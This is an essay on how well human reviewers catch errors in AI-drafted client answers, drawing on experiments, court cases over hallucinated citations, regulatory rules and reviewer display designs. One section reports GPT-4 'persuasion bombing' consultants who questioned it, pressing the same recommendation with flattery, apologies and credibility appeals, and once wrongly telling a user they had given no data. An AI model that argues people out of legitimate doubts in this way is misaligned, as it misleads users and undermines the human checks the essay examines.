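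Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study had 20 minutes per question and still did no better than the AI. They may have lacked the background to use the time well. A savings specialist would probably find the 2024 terms in 20 minutes, but hardly any bank will give her that long for a question about £50.

### When nobody tells the reviewer the result

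The third experiment added immediate feedback for one group, who also earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer. They followed the AI's wrong answers 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. This is better than general suspicion of the AI, which would have made them reject more of its right answers too.

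A bonus and feedback raised participants' accuracy from 31% to 46% when the AI was wrong, and from 42% to 64% when they worked without AI. Because the second gain was larger, a wrong AI answer now left people about 19 points below what they could do alone, up from about 12 points before the bonus and feedback. The estimates without AI in this experiment rest on one puzzle per person, so the widening of the gap is less certain than the gap itself.

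Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. That slightly favours feedback as the explanation, but the bonus rewarded accuracy much less directly than 20 cents for a right answer. The £6 was for questioning the chatbot in a way that another AI could successfully imitate.

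Most reviewers of client answers get little feedback. Mrs Hale will discover the real charge when she withdraws her money, perhaps weeks later, and her complaint may go to a different department, so the specialist may go on believing that the draft she approved was good.

### When the tool or a colleague has a good record

A reviewer may also try less because the AI is usually right. Dell'Acqua gives a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A person can either follow the AI or make an effort that is certain to find the right answer. They make the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong is high enough to justify it.

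Suppose a bank's reviewer weighs the effort of checking a draft against the value of a right answer, and finds checking worthwhile only when the draft has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If every draft has a 20% chance of being wrong, she checks them all and no errors get through. If the bank installs a better AI and the chance falls to 5%, she checks none of them, and 5% of clients get a wrong answer. Clients get more wrong answers with the better AI, even though the reviewer made a sensible choice both times.

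Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at maths to interview. Some got recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some from one that was right about 75% of the time, and some from a perfect AI, while others had no AI. The instructions included the accuracy of the recruiter's AI. The two imperfect AIs were prediction algorithms, so the recruiters were not checking written drafts.

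The recruiters with the better AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the weaker AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, around 20 seconds, whereas the weaker AI made recruiters work harder and added about 10 seconds. The two AI groups did not differ significantly on Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of application sections they clicked open.

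The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters made the right decision about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance. The weaker AI had a clearer lead only on a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and even that lead was of borderline statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had always followed it, so in his view they relied on it too little. He also notes that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, and this wording may have affected the recruiters more than the percentages did. He expects the finding about time to hold up better than the one about accuracy, which seems right. The experiment is decent evidence that people adjust their effort to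 a tool's reputation, but weak evidence that a better tool leads to worse decisions.

A colleague's approval could have the same effect as a tool's reputation. An adviser has good reason to be less suspicious of a Caddy answer that a supervisor has approved than of a raw draft. Experiments in which two people review the same AI draft are hard to find, but the earlier arithmetic illustrates the possible effect.

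If 400 of 2,000 drafts are wrong, a first reviewer with d′ = 2 and equal stakes corrects 248 and leaves 152. A second reviewer who knows this faces an error rate of 7.6% instead of 20%, and should raise their threshold for calling a draft wrong. They would then catch 40% of the remaining errors, or 61, even if they were just as able as the first reviewer and had a completely fresh view of each draft.

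Suppose the second reviewer believes that the first catches 95% of errors. They then expect only 1% of the drafts to be wrong, so their catch rate falls to 10%, and they catch about 15 of the 152 errors. The first reviewer might also be less careful because they expect a second check. Together, the two could then catch fewer errors than one reviewer who believed nobody else was checking.

### When the AI argues back

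Some reviewers can question the AI about its draft, but this can fail as a check. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article by Walsh from the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

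When consultants questioned a recommendation, as careful reviewers should, GPT-4 argued at greater length for the same answer. It first produced more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept its original conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of arguments and appeals to credibility and rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and told the user that they had not supplied any financial data.

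Walsh mentions no comparison group, so we can't tell from the study how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation because of these replies. Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that GPT-4 is a 2023 model and that the task may not have a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation isn't a fault. But the task closely resembles the one in the earlier Boston Consulting Group experiment, where researchers scored answers as right or wrong. His point about the model's age is harder to answer, because newer models may respond to criticism quite differently.

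Questioning a chatbot can also help people catch its errors. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people answered correctly in 72 conversations where the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot had switched to the right answer. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail with a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

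Whether a reviewer catches an error seems to depend on what she looks for in the AI's reply. A specialist who asks the bank's AI, "Are you sure about the £49?" will get an argument or an apology. If she instead asks which accounts clause 14 covers, the reply might mention January 2026, a date she can check against Mrs Hale's record.

### When is it sensible to follow the AI?

In several of these experiments, people would have scored higher if they had trusted the AI more. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the chatbot was wrong in 192 cases, and people got 72 of those right. But they must also have got wrong about 100 of the 576 cases in which the chatbot was right. Following it every time would have given them about 30 more right answers.

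Even Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was wrong about half the time, helped on balance. In the first experiment, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone, so their decision to use it seems reasonable.

But a firm doesn't pay a reviewer to match the AI's average. A reviewer who follows the AI every time will score 98% if 98% of the drafts are right, and will catch nothing. Each cause of missed errors therefore has a sensible version and a mistaken one:

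| Cause | Sensible response | Error of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare | Wanting stronger evidence before flagging a draft | Treating a wrong fee as no worse than a needless check |
| The draft comes first | Giving weight to a tool that is right more often than you are | Counting the passage it cites as a second opinion |
| The draft reads well | Approving the style | Taking good style as a sign of accuracy |
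| Time is short | Relying on the draft when your own quick answer would be worse | Replacing a doubtful answer with a guess |
| Somebody else has checked | Looking less hard if you know that they catch most errors | Assuming that they do |
| The AI argues back | Changing your mind because of a new source | Changing your mind because of a longer reply |

Skipping a check can be sensible for the reviewer but bad for the client. The specialist saves a few minutes each time she skips the search for the 2024 terms, and the draft is usually fine, as she expects. When it isn't, Mrs Hale pays the extra £50. The specialist can judge accurately how much the saved minutes matter to her because she feels the pressure on her time all day, but she may never hear about the £50.

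## What has slipped past review in client work, and who answered for it?

Most review failures that become public involve government reports and court filings, because outsiders read those closely and often have a reason to look for mistakes. People outside the bank are unlikely to hear that Mrs Hale paid £99 after a letter gave the amount as £49.

### Deloitte's invented footnotes

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on the computer system behind its welfare penalties. In a letter to the finance department on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said that before issuing the report, staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform, MyAssist, for two publishing tasks. They pasted in a summary of a court case and asked for a shorter version. They also pasted in their draft citations and the complete source list, and asked the AI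 to finish the citations in the correct style. By Deloitte's account, the AI worked from text that staff supplied and did not search a document collection.

The whole Deloitte team had taken training that stressed reviewing all outputs against the sources. Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the AI's output and corrected some errors but missed others. Four academic sources in the published report appeared to be wrong, including two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, adds that the report contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

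The reviewers and the client both missed the invented book, although this is among the easiest errors to check for, since the book shouldn't match anything on a genuine source list. The client put the report on its website. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the book because Crawford works at the same university and the title was outside her field. He concluded that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", and alerted the media.

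The finance department learned of the errors in Deloitte's report from the news, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), an Australian Greens party press release about a Senate hearing. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of the A$440,000 contract, or about 22%.

Deloitte wrote in September that the AI's output had been reviewed in line with the firm's training and policies. In its chief executive's apology of 14 October, however, it accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". These accounts could both be partly true if, for example, somebody read the output but never compared it with the sources. The difference matters to other firms because enforcing the existing process may be enough if reviewers skipped it, but the process itself needs improving if they followed it and still missed errors.

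After the newspaper's enquiry, Deloitte checked the report again, found more AI errors and produced a corrected version. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had to replace that version too, in February 2026, to make further corrections (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025). The department doesn't say whether AI caused these later errors.

### Errors that opposing lawyers found

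On 9 April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in a bankruptcy case. Nine days later, it apologised for them in a letter to the judge (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that the firm didn't name the AI tool, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool retrieved documents.

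Two checks should have caught the errors. The first was the lawyers' own: the firm's office manual requires them to check every AI answer and citation independently, and they get access to AI only after two training modules that tell them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm admitted that its AI policies were not followed. The second check, a general review of citations, AI-generated or not, missed the AI's errors and others that seem to have been human mistakes. The second reviewer may have assumed that the first check had been done.

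The firm corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion without marking which errors came from AI. Many of the corrections change only the page number in a citation to a real case, an error that AI checkers often missed in Verma's tests of legal citations. Other errors were easier to spot. The motion quoted a section of the Bankruptcy Code as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side, but anyone who opened the section could have seen that it didn't contain those words. The firm removed the quotation.

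Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side of the case, found the errors. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* recounts that a few months earlier, Boies Schiller lawyers had apologised for missing AI hallucinations in a filing against Amazon. The hallucinations came from a lawyer at a firm they were working with. It makes sense that people look harder for mistakes in an opponent's work than in a colleague's, though two cases can't prove much and the lawyers involved were probably different.

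In August 2026, lawyers for a Los Angeles homeowner found similar errors in filings for the insurer State Farm. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that a lawyer at an outside firm had used Irys, a legal AI tool. She wrongly believed that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally. Seven citations across eight filings referred to cases that didn't exist, and some quotations did not appear in the cases she cited.

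Irys can search documents. According to Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, its current documentation describes a case-law search and a separate function for checking citations, but this doesn't show which features the lawyer had or used. The lawyer may have received either answers based on retrieval or text that the model wrote from memory.

The lead trial lawyer didn't know that his colleague had used AI, so he had no particular reason to look for invented cases, but he accepted full responsibility for the filings. The judge ordered one of State Farm's lawyers to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that this was one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the State Bar of California.

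Even with a real connection to Westlaw, the answers would have needed checking. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by a US appeals court in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's own AI product, CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the case as an example of errors from research systems that use retrieval. That makes *Farris* the closest of these court cases to the drafts that a bank or advice charity has to review.

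### A chatbot with no reviewer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Airline employees later told him that Air Canada didn't allow this (Rivers, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

Nobody at Air Canada was supposed to approve the chatbot's answer before the customer saw it. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, notes that the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but he didn't open it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so we don't know whether the chatbot retrieved that page or just attached a link to a standard phrase.

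An employee who opened the link would have caught the error, since the page contradicted the answer. The error in Mrs Hale's letter would have been harder to catch, because the page behind her link supports the wrong charge. Moffatt could have opened the link too, but Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, did not expect a customer to know that one part of the airline's website was less reliable than another.

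There was no reviewer to blame for the error, and Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers rejected this and held the airline responsible. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Rivers found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

### What the count of court cases includes

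Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court cases involving AI errors. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker, which reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

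Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI had made up. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries involve invented cases, but others involve false quotations, misdescribed real cases or repealed laws. A few of the people who relied on the AI were expert witnesses or judges.

Only a minority of these cases involve a professional who should have checked the AI's work. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 US entries in October and found that 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. Only 116 of those 587 recorded a professional sanction.

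The database also can't show how often retrieval was involved. Only 117 of the entries involving lawyers name a tool. ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. Where no tool is named, the court usually inferred that AI had been used but didn't learn which one.

The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, and he doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

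Some of this fall may be temporary, because cases seem to be added to the database late. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin has since added over 200 older cases, and he will probably add more to the recent quarters too.

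Even a complete list of failures would not show what share of errors reviewers catch. When a reviewer stops an invented citation, the court never sees it and nobody publishes anything. Ten published failures could mean that reviewers missed ten errors out of eleven or ten out of ten thousand.

Public cases also overrepresent errors that outsiders can detect. Opposing lawyers can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist, without knowing anything about the client. To find the error in Mrs Hale's letter, an outsider would need her account record and the 2024 terms. Such errors could be more common in client letters than invented citations and still hardly ever become public.

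### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Professional and regulatory rules usually make somebody responsible for checking, but leave open how much checking is enough:

| Rule or ruling | Date and status | Whom or what it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 | July 2024; advisory | US lawyers, who are bound by their own state's rules | Checking that suits the tool and the task, and clear policies from managers |
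| *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* | June 2025; High Court judgment | Lawyers in England and Wales | Checking AI research against authoritative sources |
| FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | In force; a June 2024 notice confirmed that they apply to generative AI | US brokerage firms | Supervision of client communications, with advance approval for some |
| UK Consumer Duty | In force since July 2023 for products on sale | Financial firms with retail customers | Communications that customers can understand and use to make decisions |
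| Guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator | Draft of March 2026 | Significant automated decisions about people | A person with the authority and understanding to change the outcome |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law since August 2024; original start date for these duties August 2026, with a delay proposed in November 2025 | High-risk AI systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively |

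The American Bar Association's opinion suggests that a tool built for legal work may need less independent verification, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from experience to rely on it. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts may not have to read every contract if they have already checked a smaller set by hand and found the tool's summaries accurate.

That is sensible if the test resembles the real work. But the State Farm lawyer also thought she had reason to trust her tool, and she was mistaken about what it did. Vaquill reports that the court in *Farris* warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A firm that wants to check less needs results from its own tests, since a supplier's reputation doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

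In *Ayinde*, the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities were invented. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, including advice to clients. They also required the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not stopped the problem.

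In May 2026, a judge in a London insolvency case found that the international law firm Pinsent Masons had misled the court twice. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that the firm first supplied invented citations, then used AI to help draft its letter of explanation, which was also inaccurate. The firm and three of its solicitors now face referral to their regulator.

In finance, whether a message needs approval before it is sent depends partly on how many people receive it. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, generally requires a qualified manager to approve material before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A letter to one client counts as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but may review selectively, even after it is sent. An adviser at Morgan Stanley can therefore usually send a client an answer based on an AI draft without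 anyone else approving it first.

Mrs Hale's bank would come under the UK's Consumer Duty. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces it, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. The bank must communicate in a way that helps customers make good decisions, whether a person or a model writes the letter. The duty also expects firms to test and monitor important communications where appropriate, but it doesn't explicitly require an employee to read every draft.

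The data protection guidance is stricter about the reviewer's role, but an explanation of a savings charge would usually fall outside it.

Article 14 is the only one of these rules that names automation bias. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, it also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

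Most client answers won't qualify as high-risk under the Act. Its list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or help authorities decide who receives public benefits. It also includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not similar tools that law firms use to advise clients.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A bank with a system on the high-risk list needs to check which date applies, but Article 14 would probably not cover its savings chatbot in either case.

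None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate.

### Does making the reviewer responsible help?

Some critics think rules of this kind can do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He says research suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that requiring oversight anyway makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets the agency and the supplier avoid responsibility for its faults.

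Green proposes that an agency first be required to justify using the algorithm at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it must also show evidence that the oversight works, and the public should be able to review the plan before the agency adopts it.

The second step fits some client services fairly well. Caddy's supervisors, for example, met an accreditation requirement regardless of how many errors they caught. A bank could tell its customers that "an expert checks every answer" without measuring what the expert misses.

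The first step is too broad for drafts written from documents. Green mostly had in mind algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the overseer often has nothing to check those predictions against. A reviewer can check a quoted clause against the original, as the medical transcriptionists could check a draft against the recording. Green's objection applies more to errors such as Mrs Hale's, where the reviewer has to notice that the draft relies on the wrong source.

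In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The title compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although the design of the automation had made their job harder.

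Sullivan & Cromwell's apology comes close to this pattern. The firm called its AI policies "clear and rigorous" and attributed the failure to people not following them. That may well be accurate, but it draws attention away from whether an emergency motion left enough time to check every citation. But the partner who signed the letter took responsibility himself and did not name a junior lawyer.

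Responsibility fell on different people in the other cases. Deloitte's chief executive apologised and the firm paid part of the money back. The lead lawyer for State Farm accepted responsibility for work he didn't know involved AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. That judge evidently considered what the last reviewer had a fair chance to check.

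These cases are a weak test of Elish's argument, though, because court rules already make lawyers personally responsible for what they sign. They don't show what would happen to a savings specialist who had ninety seconds to approve a draft. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, read *Moffatt* and the penalties for lawyers as making organisations and professionals responsible for how they verify AI output. If that reading is right, a bank that gives its specialist ninety seconds should also expect questions about the time limit.

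Judges reply to both critics that professionals check their work because they must answer for it. In Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*, a judge advises lawyers not to sign if they have not made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Without personal responsibility, each person in a chain could assume that someone else had checked, or blame the software.

The reply is consistent with the signal detection model, in which a reviewer catches more errors when the consequences of missing one are worse. She also flags more correct answers as wrong, so the firm has to be willing to accept those false alarms.

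But a penalty influences the reviewer only as far as she expects somebody to discover the error. Vaquill found that the median payment in US cases involving lawyers was $3,000, counting only payments above $1. If an invented citation has a 50% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $1,500, which would justify several hours of checking. If a wrong fee in a client's letter carries the same penalty but has a 1% chance of reaching the reviewer's manager, the expected penalty is only $30. Opponents look for errors in court filings, whereas Mrs Hale trusts the letter she receives.

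It is hard to tell whether penalties have made lawyers check more. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. Vaquill's count of US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by mid-October 2026. But far more lawyers were also using AI. In one survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms used it for work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Wider use could therefore explain the rise in cases, even if each user had become more careful.

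Penalties have become harsher in some courts. The law firm Steptoe describes two rulings from June 2026. A federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case because both sides had filed invented citations, and an appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers whose errors had been defended as typos. If the quarterly count keeps falling once late entries are added, rulings like these may be part of the reason, although better models would produce the same trend.

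Courts also punish lawyers partly for what they do after the error comes to light. Vaquill quotes two appeals courts that would probably or possibly have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. That gives lawyers a good reason to admit errors quickly, which helps courts and clients, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone check the next draft more carefully.

Personal responsibility seems most likely to help when the reviewer can find the error and has time to look. Fear of a complaint could lead the savings specialist to open clause 14, but it won't help her notice that clause 14 is the wrong clause. *Ayinde* is useful because it also holds the people in charge responsible, and they decide how much time a reviewer gets and which documents she can see.

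## What should the reviewer see, and in what order?

Managers also decide what appears on the reviewer's screen beside the draft. When the £49 draft reaches the savings specialist, six common ways of supporting her check would show her quite different things:

| Support | What the specialist sees |
|---|---|
| The whole source | The 2026 terms, including page one, which limits them to accounts opened from January 2026 |
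| Retrieved passages | Clause 14, probably without page one |
| An AI explanation | A paragraph on why clause 14 makes the charge £49 |
| Highlighted doubts | A coloured mark on "£49", if the software suspects it |
| A general warning | "AI can make mistakes" |
| Her own answer first | Mrs Hale's message and account record, with the draft hidden until the specialist has entered a fee |

Most experiments on these displays test whether people notice that an answer conflicts with the evidence. They are less informative about errors like Mrs Hale's, where the source supports the draft but doesn't apply to the client.

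### The source, passages from it, or an AI explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared whole sources, retrieved passages and AI explanations in one experiment. They recruited 162 paid volunteers from the American public and asked each to check 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% were wrong because the researchers had told the AI to write plausible but false answers, including an answer that gave Canada as the location of a Scottish study.

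The AI worked from the full text of each article and didn't search a document collection. A third of the volunteers could read the whole article as a PDF. Another third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search, and the rest saw an AI explanation of the answer. The last two groups couldn't open the article.

| Support | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Catch rate (derived) | False-alarm rate (derived) |
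|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues don't report the last two columns, but they follow from accuracy (*A*) and acceptance (*C*). Accuracy counts the wrong answers people rejected and the right answers they accepted. Acceptance counts the wrong answers they accepted and those same right answers. If *r* is the share of right answers that people accepted, then

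*A* = 0.3*h* + 0.7*r*

*C* = 0.3(1 − *h*) + 0.7*r*

Subtracting one from the other removes *r* and leaves *A* − *C* = 0.3(2*h* − 1), so

*h* = ½[1 + (*A* − *C*)/0.3].

For the explanation group, *A* − *C* is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives a catch rate of about 41%. These rates are approximate because they come from group averages. But Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on the wrong answers directly, and the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups. They don't report a significant difference between passages and the full article, so the passages' lead may be due to chance.

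These differences didn't show up in overall accuracy, where the three groups were within five points of each other and the gap wasn't statistically significant. Out of 100 answers, people shown explanations missed about 18 wrong ones and rejected one right one, for a total of 19 mistakes. People shown passages missed six wrong ones and rejected 11 right ones, for a total of 17. But a client would receive three times as many wrong answers from the explanation group.

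Accuracy would be even more misleading if fewer answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and people kept the same catch and false-alarm rates, accuracy would be about 95% with explanations, 90% with the full article and 84% with passages. A manager choosing by accuracy would therefore pick explanations, the display that let the most errors through.

In the signal detection model, the three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of roughly 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept an answer.

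People may instead have simply followed the explanation. The researchers had asked the AI to justify every answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Volunteers who always followed it would have caught those errors and few others, and would hardly ever have rejected a right answer. The volunteers had also been told that a different AI would check the answer, but that AI had been instructed to defend it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against explanations that argue for the draft. An AI that looked for errors might help more.

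The volunteers didn't notice the problem. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements, and the group given explanations rated its support the most useful. That group also put more trust in the AI that had written the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for passages). Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. A bank that chose a display by asking its reviewers which one they preferred could easily pick the wrong one.

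Passages helped less when an answer drew on many parts of the text. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, though that gap could be chance. People with passages accepted fewer of these answers, possibly because they rejected whatever they couldn't confirm. A reviewer given three paragraphs to check a letter about charges, notice periods and tax may have the same trouble.

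How the software picks the passages also matters. Irons and colleagues searched for text that matched the AI's answer, which was safe because they searched only the right article. At the bank, a search for "90 days' interest" would find clause 14 again. A new search using Mrs Hale's question and the year she opened her account would be more likely to find the 2024 terms.

### Evidence without a verdict

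Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, examined which parts of an AI's work help a checker. In this Google DeepMind study, paid online workers judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web for evidence on each sentence. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw either nothing from the assistant or one or more of its search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score.

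The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was lowest, and its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time. Search results with quotations worked best. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, they raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people without help.

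Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. A verdict with only a confidence score had a similar effect when the verdict was wrong, even though the scores on those sentences never exceeded 62%. People evidently didn't take a low score as a reason to ignore the verdict.

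Showing reviewers arguments for both sides has had mixed results. One of the ten groups saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The arguments didn't mislead people, but they didn't help either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking study, tested a similar idea. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that opposing explanations make people less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

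Another option is to show two possible answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to questions where the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. If the bank's screen showed the specialist both £49 and £99, she would at least have a reason to ask why they differ. But the system can show £99 only if it has found the 2024 terms.

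Evidence may also help reviewers less as they improve. Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of workers, who had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate overall. A display that helps a bank's trainees could therefore hinder its specialists, and test results from the first month may not hold a year later.

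Evidence is also more useful when the reviewer can find it quickly. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that marks the supporting text or image on the web page with 92 students, who judged AI answers with and without the marks. With the marks, they correctly judged 70% of wrong answers and 86% of right ones, compared with 60% and 71% without. Since both figures rose, the students weren't just being stricter. They were also slightly faster on average with the marks, but no faster at judging wrong answers. The version without marks had no references, so the study doesn't show how much better the marks are than an ordinary link.

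This fits an earlier result. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link that opens at the right clause saves the reviewer far more effort than a link to a 40-page document, but it also takes her past page one, where the 2026 terms set out which accounts they cover. A bank could fix this by printing the document's title, date and scope above every passage.

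### Highlighting what might be wrong

The best-known experiment on highlighting took place at the consultancy Accenture, with researchers from MIT, and is one of the few to use professionals on something like their normal work. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports 140 participants, all Accenture research staff. Chakraborty is the firm's chief responsible AI officer, so he has an interest in the result.

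In the study described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, each participant had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using any sources they liked. They started with text from ChatGPT and could keep as much of it as they wanted. The article doesn't mention a retrieval step.

One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors marked in orange, and items from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out listed in blue below the text. The last group saw all of this plus purple marks on text that matched the prompt and other sources and was therefore probably right.

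| Highlighting | Omissions found | Extra time on the first and second summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | (baseline) |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Possible errors, omissions and text that was probably right | 48% | 43% and 61% |

People with plain text missed 31% more errors than those with highlighting on the first summary, and 10% more on the second. These are relative figures, so if the group with highlighting missed ten errors on each summary, the group without it would have missed about 13 on the first and 11 on the second. The article doesn't give the total number of errors, so we can't calculate a catch rate.

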